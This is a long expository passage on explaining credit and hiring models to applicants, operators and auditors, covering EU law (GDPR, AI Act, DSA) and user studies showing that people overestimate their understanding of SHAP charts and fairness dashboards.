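In the loan example, the applicant is the affected person, the loan officer is the operator, and whoever checks the model on behalf of others is the auditor. These three terms condense a longer list by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?* They argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom, and they described six roles:

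- Creators own or build the system.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions informed by those outputs.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom the decisions affect.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system.

In their loan example, customer-facing staff are operators, and more senior staff are executors because they decided how a score turns into an offer or a refusal. A loan officer may therefore be able to explain a low score but have no say over the threshold. Past borrowers are data-subjects who never see an output, so a display of scores doesn't help them. They may want to know how the bank uses their records, and whether deleting those records would change the model before the bank next retrains it.

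People can also change roles. When a judge consults a risk score before deciding on bail, the defendant is a decision-subject, and the defendant's lawyers become examiners if they appeal.

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that classifying people by role mixes up what they know with what they need. One scheme they criticise comes from *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, for which Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed practitioners and divided the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Doctors and patients could both count as consumers of a diagnostic model, but they need different explanations because they know different things about medicine.

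Suresh and colleagues describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge may come from formal study, practice with tools or personal experience, and it may concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the social setting. A loan applicant who knows nothing about random forests may still know better than anyone at the bank why their account was empty in March. Needs range from long-term goals, such as understanding a model, through objectives, such as contesting a decision or ensuring compliance with rules, to specific tasks. Assigning contesting to affected people and compliance to auditors would leave out the lawyers and activists who also contest decisions.

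The criticism is fair, but a person's role still determines what they can do with an answer and what the bank has to show them. A statistician whom the bank turns down may understand its model better than many auditors do, but has no right to read other customers' files.

### Who received explanations in practice

Early on, explanations seldom reached affected people or outside auditors. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them.

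The most common readers of explanations were the engineers who built the models and wanted to find faults in them. Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list in detail, five were for engineers, three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none was for an affected person. Counterfactuals look like advice for applicants, but the one use listed, for a model of access to Medicare, was also for engineers. No interviewee reported deploying a global explanation. At financial firms, internal risk and legal teams audited every model, and data scientists hoped explanations would help them test whether small changes to an application caused large changes in the score.

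The interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the people concerned. Some explanations took too long to compute or risked revealing private data, and realistic counterfactuals were hard to find. Explanations also often contradicted in-house experts, whose judgement most organisations still treated as the truth. This last point is a poor reason to withhold an explanation from an applicant. The explanation may be wrong, but it may also accurately describe a model that has learned something absurd, which an applicant would want to know.

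Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and civil society organisations, so they weren't a random sample. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which came out of a workshop with the same group, repeated the diagnosis but based it on the earlier interviews.

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals between April and November 2025. They describe SHAP, LIME and similar methods as standard wherever financial firms use complex models. Operators need an explanation they can put in a note to a supervisor or use to answer a regulator's question, and rarely need the mathematics behind a score. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions for any system, while ease of understanding decided whether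 staff trusted and used it. Evite and colleagues recognise regulators and the public as separate audiences but study the professionals, so their work doesn't show whether applicants now receive more than they did in 2019.

### How the audiences differ

| | Affected person | Operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did I get this result, and can I change or contest it? | Should I rely on this score, and how do I justify what I do? | Does the system work, and does it treat people lawfully? |
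| Unit examined | Their own case | One case after another | A population, including people the bank approved |
| Access needed | Their own data, the reasons, the effect of changes | The score, the reasons, the model's known weaknesses | Records of decisions and outcomes, their own tests, sometimes the model's internals |
| Who controls the display | The bank | The bank | The auditor at best, but often the bank |
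| What can follow | A correction, an appeal or a new application | Accepting the score, overriding it or referring the case | Changes to the system, a penalty or a public report |

Operators fall between users and auditors. A loan officer who handles thirty applications a week may notice that the model scores self-employed applicants harshly, but the officer sees only their own cases and seldom learns the outcomes.

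The two audiences also differ in timing, since an applicant wants an answer now and an auditor often examines decisions made months ago. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the system must then have stored its explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly. If the auditor wants to test new inputs, the system must respond as it would have at the time. Suppose the bank refuses someone in March, retrains its model in June and faces an audit in October. A dashboard connected to the current model would show how the retrained model assesses the application, not why the bank refused it in March. Keeping every old version can be expensive, especially for models that update continuously.

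The row on control matters most for auditors. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owner to decide how much each role can see. They suggest that an owner might withhold explanations that compare an applicant with similar people, since these could reveal personal data. That precaution is sensible for applicants, but if the bank that owns the system also sets the limits for examiners, it decides what evidence they can use against it.

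The consequences are different too. An applicant who wins an appeal gets a loan, and the model goes on scoring everyone else as before.

### Can one display serve both?

A bank could save a lot of work by building one display for both applicants and auditors. The argument is that if the display accurately explains each decision to the applicant, an auditor can read the same explanations and learn how the system behaves. This works only if applicants and auditors have the same question, enough individual explanations together show how the whole system behaves, and both groups can rely on what the display shows.

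Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a loan, each with an income of $30,000. The model doesn't use gender, but the minimum income it sets is $28,000 for applicants who haven't taken a career break and $34,000 for those who have. Of these applicants, 40 men and 80 women have taken a break. The bank refuses all 120 of them and tells each one "income too low".

Every one of these explanations is true, since $4,000 more in income would have secured the loan. It also answers something the applicants want to know. But the bank has refused 20% of the men and 40% of the women with the same income, and no statement about one applicant's income can reveal that. A fuller explanation that mentioned the career break would be better for the applicant and still wouldn't contain the two percentages. The auditor is asking a different question. (The percentages don't settle it either. The auditor still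 has to find out whether people who have taken a break default more often, and whether the bank could predict defaults as well without counting breaks.)

Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. If the auditor gathers all 120 refusal letters, 80 will be addressed to women and 40 to men, but the split would be the same if twice as many women had applied and the bank had refused both groups at the same rate. To calculate a rate, the auditor also needs to count the approved applicants, who received no refusal letter.

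A program can combine the individual explanations by averaging the attributions for all applicants, approved and refused, to rank the features across the whole model. In this example, income and career breaks would appear in the ranking, but gender wouldn't, because gender isn't an input to the model. The auditor has to get the applicants' gender and the bank's decisions from elsewhere.

Whoever controls a displayed explanation can make it flattering. An explanation can also be wrong without any bad intent, and the person who receives it may be unable to check it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, identified as CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, the information she received, including a score, showed that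 her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information didn't match the facts. CK had reason to be suspicious because a good score didn't fit with a refusal, but someone given a plausible but wrong explanation would have had no such warning.

### What independent access adds

Auditors therefore need evidence that the bank hasn't selected for them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they need at least black-box access, which lets them send inputs to the system and see its outputs. They can then test the actual system instead of relying on a description of it, and they can try cases that haven't yet arisen. The method works for any kind of model. In the loan example, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the career break, raising the income in both step by step. This would soon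 reveal the two cut-offs, $28,000 and $34,000, whatever reason the refusal letters gave.

These tests wouldn't show that career breaks are twice as common among the female applicants. The auditor needs the bank's records for that. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classes such records under outside-the-box access, which means access to information about how a system was developed and is used, such as training data, documentation, source code and internal test results. This information lets an auditor trace a fault to the data or to a developer's choice. White-box access means full access to the model itself, including its weights and intermediate calculations, and grey-box access means a limited view of them. With white-box access, an auditor can search for rare failures more efficiently, study the mechanism behind a fault and retrain the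 model slightly to check for harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that the results of black-box tests are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, while Casper and colleagues warn that they can mislead. Both points are right. The results show how the system responds, provided the auditor is querying the one the bank actually uses, but they cover only the inputs the auditor tried. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also prepare for them. These limits matter less for a loan model with a dozen features, which leaves far fewer possibilities to explore than a chatbot that accepts any text. Casper and colleagues base much of their case on systems like the chatbot.

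Companies have resisted deeper access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for the career-break example, since the source code wouldn't contain the refusal rates, but it doesn't hold in general, because an auditor who can't look inside a system has no good way to find faults that appear only under unusual conditions.

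Companies also worry about leaks. One solution is an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on the model but not copy it. Whatever access auditors get, Casper and colleagues want them to state it, because finding no problems in a few hundred queries is weaker evidence than finding none in a full inspection.

### The case for a layered display

One display could still serve both audiences if it had several layers. The top layer would tell an applicant the decision, the main reasons for it and the changes that would have altered it. The next would show figures on how the bank treated other people with similar applications. The bottom layer would give auditors complete error tables, past decisions and a way to run their own tests.

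The framework of Suresh and colleagues supports this design because it separates tasks from the people who perform them. Detecting discrimination is a task for both an auditor checking compliance and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. A woman who reads "income too low" has no reason to suspect discrimination until she sees the refusal rates of 40% and 20%. She needs figures about a population to pursue a question that began with her own case.

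Auditors need to see individual cases. To check whether the bank told applicants the truth, they must see the same explanation that each applicant saw. This check is simple if every layer draws on one stored record of each decision. Separate systems for customers and inspectors could easily come to give different explanations of the same decision.

Applicants can also contribute evidence. They know whether the bank has their job history right, which a table of error rates won't show. Suresh and colleagues cite theorists of participatory research who argue that people on the ground are often better placed than developers to spot errors. A layered display could let applicants report such errors and show auditors where the reports cluster.

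The middle layer carries risks. If only three people in a village applied for a loan, publishing the village's refusal rate lets neighbours learn about each other. The bank would therefore have to suppress figures for small groups, which may be the groups that most need checking. Lenders may also fear that applicants will use detailed information to game the model. Restricting access by role, as Tomsett and colleagues propose, addresses some of these risks. The auditor's layer must also let auditors take the records away and query the model without going through the bank's charts. If the bank alone decides what goes into the lowest layer, the auditor can only read the bank's own account.

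### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

European Union law mostly specifies what information people may obtain and leaves open how to display it. Its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), mentions visualisation only as something to use where appropriate.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its introductory recitals. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in CK's case that Article 15(1)(h) does give people this right.

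Austria's data protection authority had already ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the information. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but an Austrian court found in 2019 that it had broken the law. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, so CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

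The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, since most people couldn't follow either. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does. A system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. If the actual result differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had sent her, as the Austrian court suspected, the company also had to explain why.

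The court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It found that an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

Under the ruling, the affected person receives a short, intelligible account, while a public body can examine the protected material behind it. The GDPR also lets supervisory authorities demand any information they need for their work. In the loan example, a bank that made its decisions automatically would probably have to tell a refused woman how much more income she needed and that it had counted her career break. The ruling does not require it to tell her how often it refuses other women. If loan officers really make the decisions, the bank may not have to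 give her this explanation.

### What legal experts made of the charts

It is unclear whether the usual explanation methods meet the GDPR's requirements. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, put the question to experts on law and AI. They approached about thirty, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

An imaginary bank used a random forest, trained on a corrected version of the German Credit data, to decide on loans. The forest was right in about 82% of test cases. Participants filled in the questionnaire as if they were the bank's legal adviser. Each saw a global SHAP chart and two of these three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the customer, a table of altered applications that the model would have accepted, and a pair of rules, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval. Participants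 judged these for two refused customers. The model had classed both as high risk, correctly for one and wrongly for the other.

The experts found that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. Their views on compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not name any method that satisfied the GDPR. How lawful an explanation seemed depended closely on whether it would help customers exercise their rights, for example by contesting the decision. This matches the purpose the Court of Justice gave to the right.

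The answers for the two customers differed little, so State and colleagues combined them. With nine participants, the similarity could be due to chance. It is also what one would expect from the charts, since an attribution explains a mistaken score just as neatly as a correct one.

The study is small and shows how specialists reason. It does not measure how many lawyers agree or how well applicants understand the charts. State and colleagues also assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful. They acknowledge that a bank and its customers may have different interests, so a real legal adviser would have to consider whether that assumption holds.

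### Operators and applicants under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems clear enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Both articles mainly serve operators such as the loan officer.

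Under Article 86, someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right can apply when a person made the decision with the help of a system's output. It therefore covers many loan decisions made by human officers, though only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

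None of these three articles requires a check of outcomes across groups, as New York City does for automated hiring tools.

Most of the duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were late. The rules that include Articles 13 and 14 will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) lists credit assessment and employment among the uses affected. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

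Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, and the remainder has generally applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended *Article 113*. But the right in Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define these are in the postponed part. A refused applicant may therefore be unable to rely on it before December 2027. The set of authorities that will supervise the Act is also incomplete. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in 2026, only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their official contact points.

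### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides for more outside scrutiny. The largest platforms must keep a public, searchable repository of the advertisements they show, listing who paid for each one and whom it was aimed at. They must also give researchers access to data for studying risks to society. A user may want to know why one advertisement appeared in their feed, but a researcher checking whether fraudulent investment schemes are targeting pensioners needs to search all of them.

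The platform still runs the repository, and this caused trouble at X, formerly Twitter. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced a fine for three breaches, one concerning the blue tick on paid accounts and two concerning outside scrutiny. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found the advertising repository insufficiently transparent and unreliable to access, which kept researchers and civil society organisations from examining possible threats. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that researchers could no longer obtain data independently and met many obstacles when they applied to X for it. The Commission gave X 90 working days to fix both faults. A user who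 only wanted to know why a particular advertisement had appeared would not have seen either fault.

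## Understanding: how it is measured and what studies found

A company can explain a decision in plain language, as the Court of Justice requires, and still leave the customer with a wrong idea of how the system works. Researchers measure understanding in two ways. Subjective understanding is how well people believe they understand a system, which they are asked to rate, often from 1 to 7. Objective understanding is how well they answer test questions about it. The two often differ, so a study that collects only ratings can make a dashboard look more helpful than it is.

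### Three kinds of test question

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, distinguish fact, simulation and articulation questions. Fact questions test whether someone knows what a term or number means. For the loan model, one might be "What does the bar 'income: +0.30' show?" Simulation questions ask for a prediction of what the model will do, such as "An applicant scores 0.48 and the threshold is 0.60. Would $10,000 more income be enough?" In the earlier example it wouldn't, because the score would rise only to 0.56. Articulation questions ask for an explanation in the person's own words, such as how the bank decided to refuse a loan. A full answer would include both the features that lowered the score and the bank's threshold.

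The format of a question affects the result, so a single question is a poor guide to what one person knows. Verheyden and colleagues asked 70 people what an "impact ratio" of 0.75 means. The correct answer is that one group succeeds at 75% of the rate of the best-treated group. Participants first chose from a list of answers and then defined the term themselves, with the list still on the screen. Before using the dashboard, 40 people chose the right answer, but 16 of them got no marks for their own definition. Some had presumably guessed. Of the 30 who chose a wrong answer, 11 went on to define the term correctly.

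People can also predict a model's outputs accurately while misunderstanding how it reaches them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort line charts into two classes. Shading on each chart indicated which stretch of the line the AI had used. Participants practised on 20 charts, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. The same could happen with the loan model if someone predicted refusals from applicants' age when the model used their length of employment. Because the two tend to rise together, the predictions would often be right, but they would fail for a 50-year-old who had just changed jobs.

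In the same experiment, Baer and colleagues tested how much faithfulness matters to readers by varying how far the shading overlapped with the stretch that determined the answer. Participants predicted less accurately when the overlap was 70% or 55% than when it was complete, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with complete overlap, only some participants predicted well above chance.

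### The illusion of explanatory depth

Long before anyone built model dashboards, psychologists had found a gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they do when tested. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure of experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower.

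Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for mechanisms than for facts (such as the names of capital cities) or procedures (such as cooking pasta). One likely reason is that people can easily tell whether they know a capital but have no clear idea of what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain. Another is that people who can name the parts of a device tend to assume they know how the parts work together. Keil wrote in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that most people overestimate their own understanding.

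A chart of feature attributions could easily produce the same illusion, because it shows the parts of a prediction but not how the model combines them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, using a random forest that predicts from seven features whether borrowers will default. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with its predicted risk. Red cells marked feature values that raised the risk and blue cells marked those that lowered it, with the strength of the colour showing the size of the SHAP value. Participants could also load other requests or enter an imaginary one.

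Forty people took part under supervision by video call and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding at several points on a scale where 4 meant knowing which features matter more than others and 7 meant also knowing how features interact. The average ratings were:

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
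| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants felt that the SHAP values had helped them, but rated themselves lower at the end than before they had seen any. The test had eight questions. In six, participants placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands, such as 0–20%, and in the other two they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.9.

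These scores are low, but people had learned something, since their answers were only about one band off on average. Chromik and colleagues didn't test people who had seen only the predictions, so the study doesn't show how much the SHAP values contributed. The fall in ratings after the test results is weak evidence of an illusion, because almost anyone would lower their rating after learning they had got most answers wrong. The fall after writing an explanation is stronger evidence, since nobody had yet corrected the participants. That fall was clear only in the supervised group, who spent about eleven minutes writing, compared with under seven for the online group.

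### Data scientists and six planted problems

Most of those participants had no practical knowledge of AI, but an earlier study found similar overconfidence among data scientists, so training may not be enough to prevent it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they usually met at work. The researchers then built six such problems into a test that used American census data from 1994 and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000.

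For example, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which is a common way of filling in missing values. The model learned to associate being 38 with high earnings, and its chart for age had a spike at that age. The researchers also divided one group of government workers into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt."

Eleven data scientists from the company explored the data and the model. Six used the glass-box model from InterpretML and five used SHAP charts of a model made of many decision trees. Everyone received a printed tutorial and answered questions about the charts. They found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on a scale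 from 1 to 7.

Participants noticed some problems much more often than others, which the average does not show. Ten of the eleven participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today, and eight saw that 20 wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve a model. Both points were almost raised in the questions. The other four problems required participants to notice something odd in the charts, and they did so in only 11 of 44 cases. Four were suspicious of the spike at 38, and one noticed the duplicate job categories. Another participant saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

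Eleven people from one company are too few to give a reliable rate, so Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. Participants saw charts from either the glass-box model or SHAP. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. Anyone who thought about what the charts meant should have found these explanations strange.

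Participants who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did notice something odd. But few people in any group wrote down a suspicion, and the rearrangement did not significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated it as more ready than not. Some invented reasons for what they saw. One person who had normal charts thought it was correct that the model predicted higher earnings for widowed people, because they are more likely to inherit.

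The survey also tested separately whether data scientists could read a chart and whether they knew what it showed. Four multiple-choice questions tested reading. One asked for the third most important feature, which participants could answer by finding the third-longest bar, without knowing what its length measured. Participants also had to describe the axes. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score on a local explanation measures, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half showed no understanding of the score, and many others just repeated the axis label.

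People who were more confident in their understanding did tend to read the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), but reading values off the screen is the easiest part of understanding a model. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

Readers of the glass-box charts answered more questions correctly, felt more confident and found the work less demanding than readers of the SHAP charts. This supports the case for glass-box models, but the charts differed in design as well as in the kind of model behind them, and three members of the research team had helped write InterpretML. The survey was also less realistic than the first study, because participants couldn't run their own analyses and saw only the results of common commands.

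Later work found the same overconfidence in other groups. Chromik and colleagues used a shaded table instead of standard SHAP charts, partly because experts had struggled with the charts, but lay participants still overestimated their own understanding. The next study examined measures of fairness rather than explanations of single predictions.

### FairAware and its four measures

FairAware is a dashboard that shows whether a job-matching system treats groups of people fairly. Verheyden and colleagues designed it for people without technical training, working with staff from a large human resources (HR) company. The job-matching system suggests vacancies to job seekers whose skills match, so someone it treats unfairly sees fewer suitable jobs.

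The dashboard uses four measures of fairness, which can be illustrated with the earlier loan example. In that example, people who had taken a career break needed a higher income, and the bank approved 80% of the men, 60% of the women and 70% of all applicants.

| Measure in FairAware | What it calculates | Result for women |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | The group's approval rate minus the average rate | 60% − 70% = −10 points |
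| Impact ratio | The group's approval rate divided by the rate of the best-treated group | 60% ÷ 80% = 0.75 |
| Consistency | The share of the most similar applicants who got the same decision, averaged over the group | 100% |
| What-if fairness | The share of the group whose decision would change if their gender changed | 0% |

The first two measures show a clear disadvantage, and an impact ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The last two show no problem. Changing an applicant's gender has no effect because the model doesn't use it. Consistency is perfect if "similar" applicants must match on whether they took a career break, since all applicants with a break were refused and all those without one were approved. All four results are correct. Deciding which ones matter requires judging whether the bank should count career breaks, and people can't do that without knowing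 what the measures calculate.

FairAware converts the four results to a common scale and combines them into an overall fairness score, using weights that users set. In the loan example, the score for women would be good if a user gave most of the weight to consistency and what-if fairness, but poor if the user favoured the other two measures. The home page shows the three groups with the worst scores and lets users look up others. Other pages explain the measures, let users change the weights and show how features such as age and work experience are related.

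### What 70 people learned from FairAware

Verheyden and colleagues tested the dashboard online with 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. They invented the data for 10,000 other job seekers so they could plant known biases, such as fewer listed skills on average for women and people aged 54 or over. Participants went through a tutorial, took a test, spent an average of 17 minutes on three tasks with the dashboard, and then took the same test again. Almost half of the marks were for articulation questions, about a third for simulation and the rest for facts. One simulation question asked what would happen to the overall score if a group's balance fell from 1.3% to −20%.

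The median score rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterwards, a small but statistically significant improvement. Participants may have improved partly because they saw the same questions twice, and the study had no comparison group that took both tests without using the dashboard to check this. HR employees understood how to measure fairness in recruitment about as well as job seekers did.

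People's ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26). Prior familiarity with fairness measures had a correlation of 0.51 with self-rated understanding of the dashboard, but only 0.20 with test scores. People who found the tasks demanding felt that they understood less, although how demanding they found the tasks was not significantly related to their scores. Self-rated understanding therefore seems partly to reflect whether a screen looks familiar and comfortable. Specialists' ratings are a particular risk because their familiarity may make their judgement sound more reliable than it is.

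The same mismatch appeared on individual pages. Seven people named the graph of related features as the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for its intended task, and two others couldn't read it correctly in the test. Five people who called the graph hard to interpret got full marks on it. The number of clicks, page visits and explanations opened didn't predict test scores either, perhaps because lost users click on the same things as curious users.

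Verheyden and colleagues themselves seem to have made a mistake about the impact ratio. In discussing how a misunderstanding could mislead a group, they write that a high ratio indicates unfairness. By their own definition, a ratio close to 1 means that two groups have nearly the same rate, which indicates fairness.

### Finding the worst-treated group without understanding why

In the first task, participants chose a feature that mattered to them, such as gender or age, and named the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when the answer should have been "women", and 14 were wrong. Time on task was the only significant predictor of success among the measures of understanding, effort and use, with people who took longer doing better. Neither tested nor felt understanding predicted it. (Successful participants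 were also somewhat younger.)

This is possible because FairAware does the calculations, sorts the groups and marks bad values in traffic-light colours. A loan officer who sees 0.75 in red beside "women" and 1.00 in green beside "men" can identify women as the group with the bad value without knowing whether 0.75 is a ratio, a difference or a probability. The officer needs only enough time to find the right row and realise that the question is about a group.

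The officer needs to understand the number to decide what to do about it. An officer who thinks a poor impact ratio means the model uses gender might propose removing gender from the application form. In the loan example this would change nothing, because the higher minimum income for people with a career break causes the difference. An officer who understood the four measures could work this out from the screen. The what-if result of 0% rules out direct use of gender, so the cause must be another feature that differs between men and women.

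The task may even overstate how well people read the dashboard. Verheyden and colleagues based the planted biases on what HR staff had told them about real hiring, so a participant who expected women or older people to fare badly could have been right without looking. Someone who guessed gender also had a good chance of being right. Giving the same task to a group without the dashboard, or planting an unexpected bias, would show how much the dashboard helped.

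The display can still help an applicant decide whether to complain, since she may need only to see that people like her fare worse. But Verheyden and colleagues warn against basing a decision on such a finding after one short session, and suggest adding quick questions to the dashboard. For example, a bank could ask an officer what would happen to the impact ratio if it approved more men and the same number of women. Officers who didn't know the ratio would fall could then see a short explanation before changing any settings.

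### Better results without better understanding

Dashboards can also help people improve a model without measurably improving their understanding of it. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare workers, mostly under 30, a model that predicts diabetes. They had 15 minutes to make it more accurate by changing its training data. They could drop features, exclude patients with extreme values or accept automatic corrections, and the program then retrained the model. One group's dashboard described the training data and its faults, another's showed the model's most important features and main decision rules, and a third group's showed both.

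In the group that saw everything, 89% raised the model's accuracy, compared with 59% and 40% in the other two groups. The group with the fuller dashboard also found it more demanding. The three groups didn't differ significantly in tested understanding, perceived understanding or trust.

Participants could improve the model by trial and error, because they saw its accuracy after every attempt, could try as often as time allowed, and were asked to keep the best version. In interviews with 30 other healthcare workers, one participant who had seen only the features and rules said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Choosing the best of many attempts on one set of test cases can also produce gains that are partly due to luck and would shrink with new patients.

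The comparison has other weaknesses. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people but excluded 22 who didn't finish the tasks or questions. The group using the fullest dashboard ended up the smallest, with 18 people, so it may have lost more of those who were struggling. No group worked without explanations, so the study can't show whether any of the three dashboards improved understanding. It found no significant difference in how well people understood the dashboards, but a comparison of groups this size can miss a modest difference.

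*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results for DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. Ten novices and ten experts in machine learning tried to produce and interpret three of the charts described earlier. All 20 succeeded with permutation importance, 18 with partial dependence and 16 with SHAP, and 18 could compare the three. The median ratings for usefulness and accuracy were both 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

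These results show that most people could operate the program and carry out the set tasks, but not whether they could predict the model's behaviour or notice a misleading chart. The high accuracy rating is only participants' opinion of the explanations, which they had no independent way to check. Novices tended to rate the explanations more favourably than experts, who were more critical of missing detail, but with ten people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations increased people's confidence in the system, but everyone in the study received explanations, so there was no comparison group. The reliability of the trust questionnaire is also doubtful, because answers to its related questions didn't agree well enough.

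### How few studies test people

Even imperfect tests with people are unusual. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. The titles or abstracts of 253 suggested an evaluation with people. After reading those papers, they found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out.

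The true share is probably higher, because the search covered phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not the common term "user study". In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainability papers that included user studies. That would be about 3% of the 18,254, although the two teams searched differently. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which had tested a method with users. By any of these figures, most explanation methods have not been tested on the people they are meant to help.

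Existing tests are often poor. Of the 128 tests that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many asked little more than whether participants thought a system was explainable. Pičulin and colleagues found that most studies lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information.

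A placebo, such as an empty explanation, is important because people may like having an explanation whatever it contains. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared empty explanations, actionable explanations and no explanation. Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent for empty and actionable explanations, within a margin the researchers had set, and was not significantly linked to how many errors people made. But people who were more satisfied with their practice session tended to make fewer errors (a correlation of −0.39), so the value of a satisfaction rating depends on what people are rating.

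### What ratings, small samples and single sessions can show

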